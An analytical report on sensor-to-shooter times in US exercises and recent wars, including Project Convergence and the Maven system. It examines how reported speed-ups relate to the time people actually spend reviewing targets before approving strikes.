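# Sensor-to-shooter times in recent wars and exercises, and the time left for human decisions

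## What is timed between detection and firing, and where a person decides

Sensor-to-shooter time is the time between a sensor detecting a target and a weapon firing at it. The sensor may be a drone's camera, a radar or a satellite, and the shooter a gun crew, an aircraft or another drone. Armed forces have long tried to shorten this interval, because many targets move or hide before a weapon can reach them. In recent years several have reported cutting it from hours or tens of minutes to minutes or even seconds, and they credit software that picks out and ranks targets, along with faster networks. Their figures come from US exercises, the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, and the 2026 war with Iran.

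The time from detection to firing is different from human review time, which is the time a person spends examining one proposed target before accepting or rejecting it. Either can fall while the other stays the same, so a short interval between detection and firing does not show how long anyone looked at the target. The US Army reported 20 seconds for a chain of sensors, networks and weapons in a staged demonstration. Israeli officers have described spending about 20 seconds reviewing a target in Gaza.

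### One target through the kill chain

The US military divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers call the sequence the kill chain. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), the list of steps goes back to a 1996 speech in which General Ronald Fogleman, then Air Force chief of staff, predicted that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything moving on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" were added later. The Department of Defense's joint targeting manual (2018) uses the same names, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes who does what at each step.

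Suppose a truck-mounted rocket launcher drives out of a wood. In the find step, a surveillance drone films it, and an analyst or a recognition program marks it as a possible target. Before the launcher appears, commanders have already decided which objects matter and which areas the drones should watch. The analyst can still dismiss the mark if the vehicle looks like a timber lorry.

Staff in the air operations center, the headquarters that runs the air campaign, fix the launcher by turning more sensors on it to confirm what it is and get coordinates accurate enough for a weapon. This may require taking a second drone off another job, and the person who decides that can refuse. Staff can also decline to make a positive identification, and without one the launcher is not a valid target. They also estimate how long the launcher will stay exposed, which sets the pace for the steps that follow.

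Sensors then track the launcher. If they lose it behind a row of buildings, staff have to repeat the fix step and sometimes the find step. An operator can stop the process here if they cannot tell whether the truck that comes out is the one that went in.

Most of the checking happens in the step called "target". Staff choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians nearby, and check the attack against the law of war, the rules of engagement (standing orders on when forces may shoot) and a list of sites that nobody may strike. Then they ask for permission. The U.S. Air Force notes that this can be the longest step because it has so many requirements, and that staff can speed it up by working on it in parallel with the others. The commander with the authority to approve the attack can refuse, and a failed check can stop it before the request reaches the commander.

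In the engage step, staff confirm again that the launcher is hostile and send the order, which the crew must receive and understand. Commanders sometimes give the crew conditional authority to fire, and the crew should then hold fire unless the conditions are met. In the assess step, sensors examine the result and someone decides whether to strike again, so a refusal at this step can prevent only the second strike.

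The process does not always pause at each of the six steps. An armed drone that spots the launcher itself can complete the find and fix steps at almost the same time, and its crew may complete the target and engage steps without a lengthy approval process. In that case, a handful of people make nearly all the decisions.

Software now works at several of these points. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain* assigns automated recognition to the find and fix steps, continuous video analysis to the track step, and ranking algorithms to the target step, and states that a human makes the final decision to engage. Such decision-support systems gather data and propose or rank targets and weapons, but a person gives the order. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) treats these systems separately from autonomous weapons because the two raise different problems.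 A common objection to decision support is that it may worsen automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking.

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* gives a fictional example of this, written by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm in war. Software gives a man a score of seven out of ten for membership of the enemy's army, just enough to classify him as a member. An analyst has three minutes to review machine-translated posts, phone contacts and camera sightings. He skips some of the evidence and confirms the score, and his command quickly signs off. Airwars wrote the story to make a critical point, so the three minutes are illustrative, not measured. The story treats examining the evidence and giving permission as separate acts, though the phrase "a human makes the final decision" covers both.

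### Who may order the attack, and when they decide

The attack on the launcher was a case of dynamic targeting, in which forces attack targets that they find, or find again, during operations. In deliberate targeting, staff study and approve targets in advance. US air forces do this through a daily order listing planned missions. Each order usually takes 72 to 96 hours to prepare, and staff typically have five in various stages at once. Dynamic targeting may have to be completed in minutes. The U.S. Air Force says the two processes have essentially the same steps and differ only in timing. It warns against equating deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones, since planners can schedule attacks on most mobile targets.

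A reported time can be short because officers examined the target before the clock started. If they approved a building last week, the interval between today's drone image and today's strike can be very short without anyone having hurried. For a launcher that nobody had seen before, the same interval would have to include the whole examination.

Engagement authority is the power to order or permit an attack, held by a named level of command. For planned missions, it normally passes to the crews who fly them. For dynamic targets, the Air Force wants the command post with the best information to hold it, and the air commander may delegate it to the director of the operations center or to the chief of its combat operations division. Some sensitive targets need approval from above the joint force commander. Each level a request must pass through adds approval wait, the time a proposed target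 spends in a queue or in transit while nobody is examining it. Delegation can therefore save many minutes without reducing the time spent examining the target, although it changes who examines it.

Clearance of fires is the check that an attack will not endanger friendly troops, aircraft or protected sites. It covers the no-strike list, the map lines and zones that regulate who may fire where, and the airspace the weapon will cross. The Air Force acknowledges that faster decisions leave staff less time to coordinate, which increases risks such as friendly fire, harm to civilians and duplicated attacks. It also expects reaction times to fall sharply when commanders set out their priorities and intent before any target appears, so part of the time saved comes from making some judgements earlier.

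### What US policy requires

Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets no minimum time for any step between detection and firing, including a person's decision. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch functions on and off. The weapon must complete an engagement within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or seek further input. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding.

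The US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve every shot. CSIS pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the 2012 version did not require a "human in the loop", a phrase that does not appear in department policy.

The directive also excludes systems that are not weapon systems, which on its face leaves out a program that only proposes targets to an officer. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argue that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that selects targets and directs force. But their proposed wording still covers only agents that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, so it might not cover software that waits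 for an officer's approval.

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the 2023 directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. On 16 September, Oliverio (2026) still cited the 2023 directive in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, a report on a hearing of a human rights commission in Congress. At the hearing, the Ukrainian AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She worried that the person pressing it often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation.

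### Where the clock starts and stops

In an invented timetable for the launcher example, the drone films the launcher at 12:00. Software finishes processing the image at 12:01, and the report reaches headquarters at 12:04. It sits in a queue until an officer opens it at 12:09. She approves the attack at 12:11, the coordinates reach a gun at 12:12, the gun fires at 12:14, and the shell lands at 12:15.

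The attack took 15 minutes from detection to impact and 14 from detection to firing. The gun fired 10 minutes after the report arrived and three minutes after approval. The data reached the gun one minute after approval. All five figures are accurate, and a press release could call any of them the "sensor-to-shooter" time. The officer spent two minutes of the attack examining the target.

A simple model shows where the rest went:

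*elapsed time = machine processing + data transfer + approval wait + human review + clearance + weapon preparation + flight − overlap*

Overlap is the time during which steps run in parallel. In the example, processing took one minute, data transfer four (three to headquarters and one to the gun), the queue five, review two, weapon preparation two and flight one. If clearance took three minutes and another officer did it while the report waited in the queue, the terms add up to 18 minutes, and subtracting the three minutes of overlap gives 15.

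Because steps overlap, removing a delay can reduce the elapsed time by less than the delay itself. If headquarters abolished the five-minute queue, review and clearance would both start at 12:04. Clearance would finish a minute after the review, and the gun could not fire until then. The elapsed time would fall by four minutes, to 11, and human review would still take two of those minutes.

Flight time can also make up most of the time from detection to impact. A shell may be in the air for under a minute and a cruise missile for more than an hour, so their detection-to-impact times can't sensibly be compared.

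### Four measures that can move separately

Elapsed time and human review time both describe a single target. Throughput is the number of targets a force processes per hour or day. Person-time per target is the total staff hours spent on targeting divided by the number of targets.

In a hypothetical cell of twelve people, eleven search images and prepare proposals, and one officer spends five minutes reviewing each proposal. At first she receives one every ten minutes. Then new software speeds up the search, and she receives one every five minutes.

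| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time, from image to firing | 40 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Human review time | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Throughput | 6 targets per hour | 12 targets per hour |
| Person-time per target | 2 hours | 1 hour |

Throughput has doubled and person-time has halved, but the officer still spends as long on each target as before. She used to review for half of every hour and now reviews for all of it, so any further increase in throughput would mean a queue, a second reviewer or shorter reviews. More generally, if *k* reviewers each handle one target at a time and the force processes *N* targets an hour, average review time cannot exceed 60*k*/*N* minutes. Strike counts can therefore give an upper limit on average review time, but only if we know how many people were reviewing and whether they had studied some of the targets beforehand. Militaries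 seldom publish either piece of information.

The table also leaves out the time analysts spent searching the images by eye before the software arrived. Some of that searching probably worked as an informal check on what was in them. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says the software saves up to 90% of the time analysts spend spotting signs of the enemy in images and video. That time came before the formal review, so review time can stay the same while the total time people spend looking at the evidence falls. Whether that is a real loss depends on how often the analysts caught mistakes that the reviewer would have missed, which none of the four measures records.

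Person-time can mislead in the other direction, by overstating how long the decision took. A first-person-view drone is a small craft that a pilot steers through its camera. CSIS counts three to six people behind a single hit by one of these drones: pilots, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who makes the call. If four of them worked for half an hour to hit one target, person-time would be two hours, even if the commander decided in ten seconds.

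### Questions to put to a figure

The Ukrainian ministry also says that coordinating a fire mission by the old manual method could take 15 to 20 minutes or longer.

The ministry measures this time from when an observer detects the target to when firing begins, so it excludes flight time. Elsewhere in the same account, the ministry refers to the time between detection and the actual strike, which would include flight time.

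It is unclear from "could take" whether the figure is an average or a best case, and the ministry gives no range. Figures from demonstrations tend to be best cases, since organizers have an incentive to publicize their fastest run.

Reported times depend on whether they come from combat or a staged test. The ministry describes wartime practice in general terms, without naming a place, a unit or a type of gun. In a staged test, the organizers may know roughly where the target is, keep the airspace empty and have the weapon loaded, so clearance, the wait for approval and preparation can take almost no time for reasons unrelated to the technology being demonstrated.

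A ministry reported this time when explaining why it invests in its own targeting software. It has an interest in reporting short times, as do companies that sell such software, and critics of a war may want to report short reviews.

The ministry's page gives no matching figure for the new method. According to Oliverio, Mysyshyn cited Ukraine as a place where AI had cut decisions from hours to minutes. That is a much slower starting point than 15 or 20 minutes, and the claim may refer to a different kind of decision. The choice of baseline can greatly change the size of the reported improvement. A new time of two minutes would be a tenfold improvement on 20 minutes and a ninetyfold improvement on three hours, even with the same software and the same officer reading the same file.

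## Staged demonstrations: the US Army's Project Convergence

The 20-second figure comes from Project Convergence, a series of experiments that the US Army began in 2020 at Yuma Proving Ground, a test range in the Arizona desert. More than 800 soldiers and civilians took part in the first one, according to the Army's *Army to build on results from first Project Convergence exercise*. They spent the late summer getting satellites, drones, robots and guns to exchange data. On 21 and 23 September they showed the results to more than 100 senior leaders, as Koester reported in *Army Senior Leaders Gather at Yuma to Witness First-Year Outcomes* (2020).

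The 20-second result began as a goal. On 10 September General John Murray, head of Army Futures Command, the headquarters behind the project, said that one of the tests would succeed only if it took less than 20 seconds. *Project Convergence aims to accelerate change in modernization efforts* (Lacdan, 2020) reported that the demonstrations would use two sensors, two shooters and two targets. In Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds*, also published before the demonstrations, Murray reported "some success" at that speed. He called the equipment "very immature technologies" and said people were recoding the software every night.

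### One shot at Yuma

The Army set its scenarios in 2035 and divided them into three phases of a land invasion. Reporters watched on 23 September, and Defense One's *Inside the Army’s Fearless, Messy, Networked Warfare Experiment* (2020) and C4ISRNET's *Inside the Army’s futuristic test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* both describe the first shot.

Satellites in low orbit took images of mock anti-aircraft missile launchers on the range. The images went to a ground station more than a thousand miles away, at Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington State, where a program called Prometheus combined them and identified targets. An operator there sent the target data to Yuma, where it appeared on a digital map. FIRESTORM, a program that matches targets with weapons, recommended a prototype long-range cannon. Operators approved, and the cannon fired at a target 40 kilometers away. The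 steps from identifying the target to sending the order took less time than the shell's flight.

FIRESTORM did work that staff would otherwise do by talking to each other. It accounted for the terrain, the available weapons, their distance from the target and the number of other threats. It also kept two weapons from firing at the same target, which operators at the time had to prevent by phone. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, reported that the program also chose shooters that would not interfere with the airspace, so software was doing part of the clearance of fires.

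Later that day the cannon hit a mock rocket launcher 56 kilometers away, and a drone flying autonomously at 300 feet hit another target with a missile. Some of the aircraft and vehicles in the scenario did not exist yet, so the Army used stand-ins.

### What the operators approved

Ten operators sat at monitors in a small warehouse, below large screens that the visitors could watch. C4ISRNET (2020) reported that FIRESTORM's recommendations appeared "often in the blink of an eye" and that operators could quickly review and approve them. A few mouse clicks sent the order to soldiers or a weapon.

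Accounts differ on what the clicks approved. Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who directed the event, said that the software located the enemy targets and that a human then said, "Yes, we want to shoot at that target." C4ISRNET reported that, for the first shot, the operators approved the program's choice of weapon. An operator can judge whether a cannon suits a target without checking whether the object in the image is a missile launcher.

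For the first shot, Prometheus processed the images in Washington State. An Army official said its accuracy was still improving. Operators at Yuma could call up images and live video, and in some engagements they sent a drone to confirm what Prometheus had found. A drone flight would probably take longer than 20 seconds, so the headline 20-second figure is unlikely to come from those engagements.

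The Army has not published how long any operator looked at a target, but the fastest runs set an upper limit. If 20 seconds covered everything from the sensor's data to the order, the human review took less than 20 seconds, because the satellite link, the image processing and the transfer from Washington also took part of that time. An officer who took two minutes to examine the target would have pushed the same run past two minutes.

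### Twenty seconds from what to what

Fox News gave the most carefully worded version of the claim. It cited unnamed "senior developers" as saying that the Army had cut the whole process from "as much as 20 minutes" to "as little as 20-seconds in some cases". This compares the slowest old time with the fastest new one. If, for example, the old method took between 8 and 20 minutes and the new one took between 20 seconds and 10 minutes, the claim would be true even though the new method would sometimes be slower than the old.

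C4ISRNET, citing Army officials, defined sensor-to-shooter time as the time between a sensor collecting data and a weapon system receiving the order to engage. It depended on the quality of the network and the number of hops the data had to make. Murray used a slightly longer interval, from the satellite to "shots fired".

Other reporters described the same drop as a faster decision. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army's Ambitious Demo Links Weapons On Future Battlefield* reported that "decision cycle time" fell from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. In *Lessons learned*, a report for the defense publisher Janes, Roque called the drop a goal for the "decision-making cycle" that the Army had "seemingly achieved", though she found the chain of events hard to follow at times. The label is misleading because it suggests that somebody used to deliberate for 20 minutes. The Army has published no breakdown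 showing how much of the original 20 minutes a person spent examining the target.

None of these times can include a shell's flight over the distances at Yuma. To cover 40 kilometers in 20 seconds, a shell would have to average 2 kilometers per second, roughly twice its speed on leaving a howitzer. Lacdan's description of the goal, to "see and hit" targets in under 20 seconds, therefore can't be right for the cannon.

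Lieutenant General James Richardson, then acting head of Army Futures Command, gave a different baseline in CSIS's *Project Convergence*, the transcript of a briefing held between the 2021 and 2022 events. He said that at the National Training Center, the Army's large exercise ground at Fort Irwin in California, it takes about 14 minutes on average from when a soldier sees the opposing force coming down a valley until rounds land on the target. After the 2021 event, he said, "we got that down to seconds". He didn't say how many seconds, in how many runs or with which weapon.

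| Account | Old time | New time | What the clock covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | As much as 20 minutes | As little as 20 seconds, in some cases | "Sensor-to-shooter", end points not given |
| C4ISRNET | 20 minutes | 20 seconds, depending on the network | Sensor data collected to weapon ordered to engage |
| Breaking Defense | Tens of minutes | Less than 20 seconds, with "some success" | Satellite to shots fired |
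| Roque | 20 minutes | 20 seconds | "Decision-making cycle" |
| Defense One | 15 minutes | Less than one minute | Sensing the target to hitting it |
| CSIS | About 14 minutes on average | "Seconds" | Seeing the target to rounds on target |

The 14-minute and 20-minute baselines measure different things. The 14-minute figure is an average, while "as much as 20 minutes" is a maximum or close to it. The 14 minutes are counted from when a soldier has already seen the enemy and include the shell's flight, whereas the 20 minutes exclude the flight and are counted from an earlier point, when the sensor data is raw and perhaps nobody has looked at it. The 14-minute figure comes from a training exercise against a moving opponent, but no account of Yuma gives a source for the 20-minute figure.

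Comparing the 20 seconds with the 14 minutes would therefore mean little, since for a fair comparison the new time would also have to run until the shell landed. Measured that way, Richardson's "seconds" would have to mean many seconds for any long-range gun.

### Misses and lost connections

Roque watched "a series of misfires" on 23 September and reported that tensions rose as people asked whether the network was the single point of failure. C4ISRNET later gave the causes of two misses. In one, a drone was supposed to use the Army's network to guide a glide bomb released by a second drone, but the connection dropped. In the other, a shell from the long-range cannon landed right next to its target but failed to explode. Defense One's reporter saw video of targets still standing in several instances.

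Murray said the misses didn't really matter. Coffman explained that the Army had come to speed up the passage of information from sensor to weapon, and that this was not "a precision fires exercise". That is a fair answer for the unexploded shell, because the order had already gone out and the timing had ended. It is less convincing for the glide bomb, because the network being tested failed partway through an attack. The Army has not said whether it counted such runs as failures, as very long times or not at all, and a figure for the fastest runs excludes them in any case.

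The successful runs also took a lot of preparation. Coffman said that passing data from satellites to weapons on the ground and in the air "took us weeks of hard coding". Murray said the team had trouble connecting ground equipment with aircraft and eventually needed a chain of small drones to relay the signal, and that crosswinds grounded flights on many days. The recognition software, which Coffman called "brittle", needed more training on rough terrain. Murray also said the Army had begun six weeks earlier with much more technology than it showed, and had deliberately worked out what would be ready.

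### Bigger events, fewer times

Richardson (2022) later wrote in *Project Convergence* that the 2020 experiment was "rudimentary and ground-centric" and "did not even reflect how we fight now". He described a much larger event in 2021, with nearly 1,500 participants from all the services, over 180 technologies and seven scenarios. He was more cautious about speed than in his CSIS briefing, writing that "in other cases" the Army had gone from minutes to seconds. Defense One's *What Worked, What Didn't at Army’s Second Connect-Everything Experiment* (2021) quotes the Army's chief of staff on "exponential progress" since the year before.

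The Army almost certainly has better numbers than these for 2021. At the CSIS briefing, Gary Lambert, who led the analysis, said that more than 300 analysts and data collectors had worked in the desert, using system logs and observers who watched soldiers use the equipment. Colonel Toby Magsig, who ran the exercise, said the Army had passed its findings to commanders at the secret and top secret levels. The time released to the public was only "seconds", without the number of runs, the median or the slowest time.

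The briefing was more specific about what went wrong. Messages giving the positions of friendly units took up 96 percent of the available bandwidth on some days. On Fridays the organizers deliberately degraded the network, and Richardson acknowledged that this had an effect but did not say how much it slowed the attacks. Soldiers had to recode recognition software after it misclassified targets. Symbols changed when they passed from one service's map to another's, so a green box on the Navy's map became a red box on the Army's. Automation sends an error like that to the gun as quickly as a correct report, and a person with only seconds to approve an attack has little chance of noticing it.

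Magsig also said that department policy still required a human decision-maker for lethal force, which goes further than the directive's wording about "appropriate levels of human judgment". But he expected that commanders, who decided by watching live video in the last war, would have to rely in the next one on small amounts of data that gave them enough trust to go ahead. If he's right, reviews could get shorter because the reviewer has less to look at.

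After 2021, the published measures shift away from time. Richardson promised greater scale and allied participation in an article published just before the 2022 event. In 2024, Coffman told reporters that the services and their allies had moved ten times as much data as a year earlier (DefenseScoop, 2024). In 2025, the Army showed a small group of reporters a virtual reconstruction of the battlefield through augmented-reality headsets (Magnuson, *Army Experiment Brings Military Closer to Joint All-Domain Command, Control Goal*, 2025). No sensor-to-shooter time seems to be public for any of these three events.

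By then the Army was building Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which replaces separate systems for artillery, airspace and logistics with shared data. The Army held the first live-fire test in September 2025. Shortly after the first shots, Major General Patrick Ellis, whose 4th Infantry Division was testing the system, said that the test had no single criterion for success or failure. He added that his team had already succeeded by firing earlier than planned, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

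### Under four minutes at Fort Irwin

In July 2026 Project Convergence came to Fort Irwin, where Richardson's 14-minute average came from. Military Times (2026) reported that the event ran for 10 days with some 10,000 participants and 90 technologies. It produced the latest published time. According to AFCEA, Ellis said that "processing time was down under four minutes per target", which he called "a pretty aggressive timeline for us".

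That is up to twelve times as long as the 20 seconds of 2020. The two figures may not be comparable, since Ellis didn't say when processing began or ended, or whether four minutes was an average. However, a whole division was now using the software against an opposing force, and its commander was pleased with a time measured in minutes. His figure is probably a better guide than the best run at Yuma to what a unit can manage over several days, although it still comes from an exercise and from the officer whose division tested the system.

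The four minutes and the earlier 14 are not directly comparable, even though both exercises took place at the same location. The 14 minutes ended with rounds on the target, whereas *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (Axios, 2026) reports that the tanks, armored vehicles and snipers in the 2026 simulated battle fired blanks. *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (U.S. Army) adds that the exercise mixed live troops with simulators and computer-generated forces. "Processing" also seems to end before a shell would land, and if so, part of the apparent gain comes from measuring a shorter interval. Some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the system because of connection problems, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned to use their tablets.

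Ellis also reported a 60 percent increase in the volume of fires, which he credited largely to better targeting and use of data. This figure measures throughput, so it does not show whether anyone spent less time examining each target.

The Army's announcement, *Army leaders* (2026), states that NGC2 can "shorten the digital kill chain" but gives no figure. In a separate claim from the same event, *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* states that a program called COA-GPT could cut planning from days or hours to seconds. COA-GPT drafts courses of action for a whole operation, so this estimate does not measure the time needed to approve a shot.

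### What auditors and evaluators have checked

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has examined this work twice in recent years without auditing any engagement times. *Defense Command and Control* (2025) reviews the Defense Department's wider effort to connect its forces, of which Project Convergence is the Army's part. GAO found that the department had no framework for tracking progress toward its goals and that units did not widely share lessons from their experiments. A senior Air Force official told the auditors that the original idea of connecting every sensor to every shooter now looked unrealistic and unhelpful.

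GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) covers the schedule and cost of NGC2, for which the Army had requested about $3.3 billion for fiscal year 2026. According to GAO, the Army Test and Evaluation Command writes detailed reports after some of the tests. Its report on an event in January and February 2026 concluded that the communications links were resilient but "not stressed to the fullest capacity", and left degraded networks to later tests. GAO's summary of that report contains no sensor-to-shooter times.

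These evaluators are the most likely source of a proper distribution of times, but they belong to the Army. In 2021 the command's head sat on Project Convergence's board of directors, and Richardson described him and his team as "completely embedded" with Army Futures Command. Lambert's analysts reported directly to Richardson, which Lambert said kept them free of pressure from the offices promoting each technology. That may well be true, but people outside the Army can't check it while the results stay classified. No published evaluation by an outside body appears to give sensor-to-shooter times for any of the events.

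### What a rehearsed run can establish

At Yuma the Army linked a satellite, a ground station in another state, a weapon-matching program and a gun, and reporters saw the gun fire. Nobody outside the Army published a measured time, but the accounts agree that the order came within seconds or at most a minute. The Army had expected people to retype data between systems at some points, but found that it could automate those transfers. Even one success like this is good evidence that the time machines take can shrink to almost nothing when the links work.

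These demonstrations do not establish how long an attack typically takes in combat. The Army chose the targets, the weapons and the day, kept software engineers on hand, and could control what else was flying over its range. Even the 14-minute average, which comes from an exercise with a live opponent, leaves out most of what slows an attack near civilians.

There is even less evidence from Yuma about the quality of human review. Testing whether operators catch mistakes requires including some targets they should refuse, such as a civilian truck wrongly labeled as a launcher. None of the published accounts mention such a target, or an operator rejecting a recommendation. If every target on the range was valid, an operator who clicked "approve" without looking would have made no errors.

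The small number of targets would be a problem even in a better-designed test. If an operator faced ten false targets and refused all ten, that result would still be compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with failing to refuse about one in four over the long run. Army Secretary Ryan McCarthy made a similar point about the software in 2020, telling reporters that "you might have seen the fourth rep. Come back when there's 400." The Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises, which one corps repeats every three months, come closer to providing that many repetitions.

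## Repeated exercises: the Maven system and how fast officers sign off targets

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which has to be able to deploy anywhere at short notice, has held the Scarlet Dragon exercises since 2020 and used them to develop the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system. Every US combatant command now has Maven, and American forces have used it in the war with Iran. The exercises have produced more kinds of figures than Project Convergence did. Besides a time for moving data, they include a staff size, a goal for decisions per hour and one officer's estimate of how many targets he can sign off.

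### From a yellow box to a strike order

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to pick out objects in drone video, because the military was recording far more than its analysts could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* illustrates the problem with a 2022 estimate by the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images.

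The current system runs on software from the data company Palantir and combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and other data on one map. In 2024 the US command for the Middle East fed it data from 179 sources. Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around each possible target. Blue outlines mark friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other places that nobody may strike, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

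An analyst checks what the models have found. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes the next steps. The software sends the detection to the people who choose targets, carries a request up the chain of command for approval, and passes the approved target to a firing unit. Afterwards, analysts use the same system to examine the damage.

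The user chooses a weapon from a ranked list of aircraft or guns, comparing them by time to strike, distance and fuel. CSIS reports that in the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user can select a boxed object, pick the weapon and order the strike without leaving the screen. A demonstration with a single user leaves out the chain of command that Probasco describes, and therefore most of the wait for approval.

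Much of the time saved was probably being spent on handovers. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that staff used to do this work in eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven until 2021, said that people used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. Cukor's percentages are surely rough, and he is defending his own project. But if they are even half right, software could save hours of staff time without reducing the time anyone has for judgement.

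Maven also takes people out of some steps. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book about the project in 2026, says the system's developers counted six points in the decision process where a human was present. With Maven, computers were replacing the human at three of them, and the human was becoming a supervisor at a fourth. Her count comes from reporting in 2023 and 2024. The total human time spent on a target could therefore fall sharply even if each remaining person worked at the old pace.

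### From 743 minutes to under one

In August 2024 Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps' deputy commander, told a conference that a "digital target pass" had taken 743 minutes (12 hours and 23 minutes) in the first Scarlet Dragon exercise, in December 2020. He said the corps could now do it in under a minute (MeriTalk, 2024).

Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* covered the same speech. It reported that soldiers and Marines used commercial satellite images and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank standing in the open at Fort Bragg. The system passed the data to a Marine missile launcher, which hit the tank.

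Cogbill's two times cover only the passing of target data. He said the exercise was to take in data, run AI on it to identify potential targets, "and then digitally pass those targets to a shooter". The times therefore exclude the search for targets, the shot and the missile's flight.

He did not say exactly when the timing started and stopped, or whether it included confirming the tank and approving the attack. If it did, people now complete both steps in less than a minute in total. If they finished both before the pass began, the improvement has no bearing on human review.

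The 743 minutes are also a poor guide to how long the work took before AI. After the October 2021 exercise, Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the corps' AI targeting, said the software had cut decision-making time from up to five hours to one hour, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Even five hours is less than half of Cogbill's starting point.

The two officers were probably timing different things. Still, a first attempt to connect Army software to a Marine launcher would take a lot of troubleshooting, and Cogbill called the early rounds "a pickup game" that relied on whichever units wanted to join. Much of the drop to under a minute may therefore reflect how well the corps had debugged its connections by 2024, and it does not show that the old method took 12 hours.

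O'Callaghan's figures come closer to comparing old with new, and he said that accuracy had also improved. But "as long as five hours" is a maximum, and "decision-making" could include hours when a request sat unopened. The 2021 exercise, the fourth in the series, was also large and unusual. C4ISRNET's *Army's Scarlet Dragon uses AI with Navy, Air Force and Marine assets* (2021) reported nearly 20 platforms and units from the other services. Bad weather ruled out live strikes that day, so nobody could time an attack through to impact.

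Accounts of the first shot differ as well. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduces the opening of an article by Manson, who dates the Army's first strike on a target found by AI to the summer of 2020, several months before Cogbill's first exercise. The two accounts may describe different shots. In Manson's, soldiers confirmed the program's choice before a message went to a rocket launcher, and the rocket destroyed a tank. That order would fit a target pass that starts only after a person has finished checking.

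The exercises have since expanded to other work. *Scarlet Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters* (St Clair, 2025) reports that in December 2025 troops and companies tested drones and defenses against drones while sharing targeting data through Maven. The closest comparable time from 2026 is the "under four minutes per target" that a division reported at Fort Irwin in July, using the Army's newer command software. Four minutes is longer than Cogbill's time, which would be expected if processing a target involves more than sending its data to a launcher.

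### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known result from Scarlet Dragon is Probasco's report that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell had more than 2,000 staff, and she says it is widely viewed as the most efficient in US military history.

If "matched" means that both cells processed the same number of targets in the same number of hours, the corps' cell spent 1 percent as much person-time on each target as the 2003 cell. For example, if each cell processed 100 targets in 24 hours, the 2003 cell would have spent 2,000 × 24 ÷ 100 = 480 person-hours on each target, and the corps' cell 20 × 24 ÷ 100 = 4.8. Other numbers of targets and hours would give the same percentage, because they cancel out.

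The same comparison leaves elapsed time completely open. A standard result about queues, known as Little's law, holds for any process that runs steadily:

*average elapsed time = targets in progress ÷ targets completed per hour*

Two cells that each complete 10 targets an hour can take different amounts of time per target. A cell with 5 targets in progress at any moment takes half an hour per target on average, while one with 100 in progress takes 10 hours. The average time is the number of targets in progress divided by the number completed per hour. Staff size is not part of the calculation, so a cell of 20 people could be faster or slower than a cell of 2,000 with the same output, or equally fast.

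It is also unclear whether human review time changed. The people the corps did without may have been searching images, retyping coordinates and telephoning other headquarters, in which case the officer who examined each target could have spent as long on it as before. Some of them may instead have been second and third reviewers, in which case each target would have received less review.

There is little evidence for the comparison with 2003. Probasco's paper cites no source for it and does not give the number of targets or hours, or define performance. Her team worked with the corps under a formal agreement. They interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, watched one development exercise in June 2023, and received data from the corps. O'Callaghan, who developed the system's use for artillery, gave them several interviews. The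 finding may still be right, but it probably came from the people with the most to gain from it.

The two staff counts may also cover different things. "More than two thousand" appears to include people who supported the 2003 cell, whereas "roughly 20" counts those inside the new one. Probasco's team saw company engineers working next to the soldiers, teaching them the system and collecting complaints. Other people had supplied the satellite images and trained the algorithms. And the 2003 cell faced a wartime enemy who hid and shot back, while the corps used practice targets.

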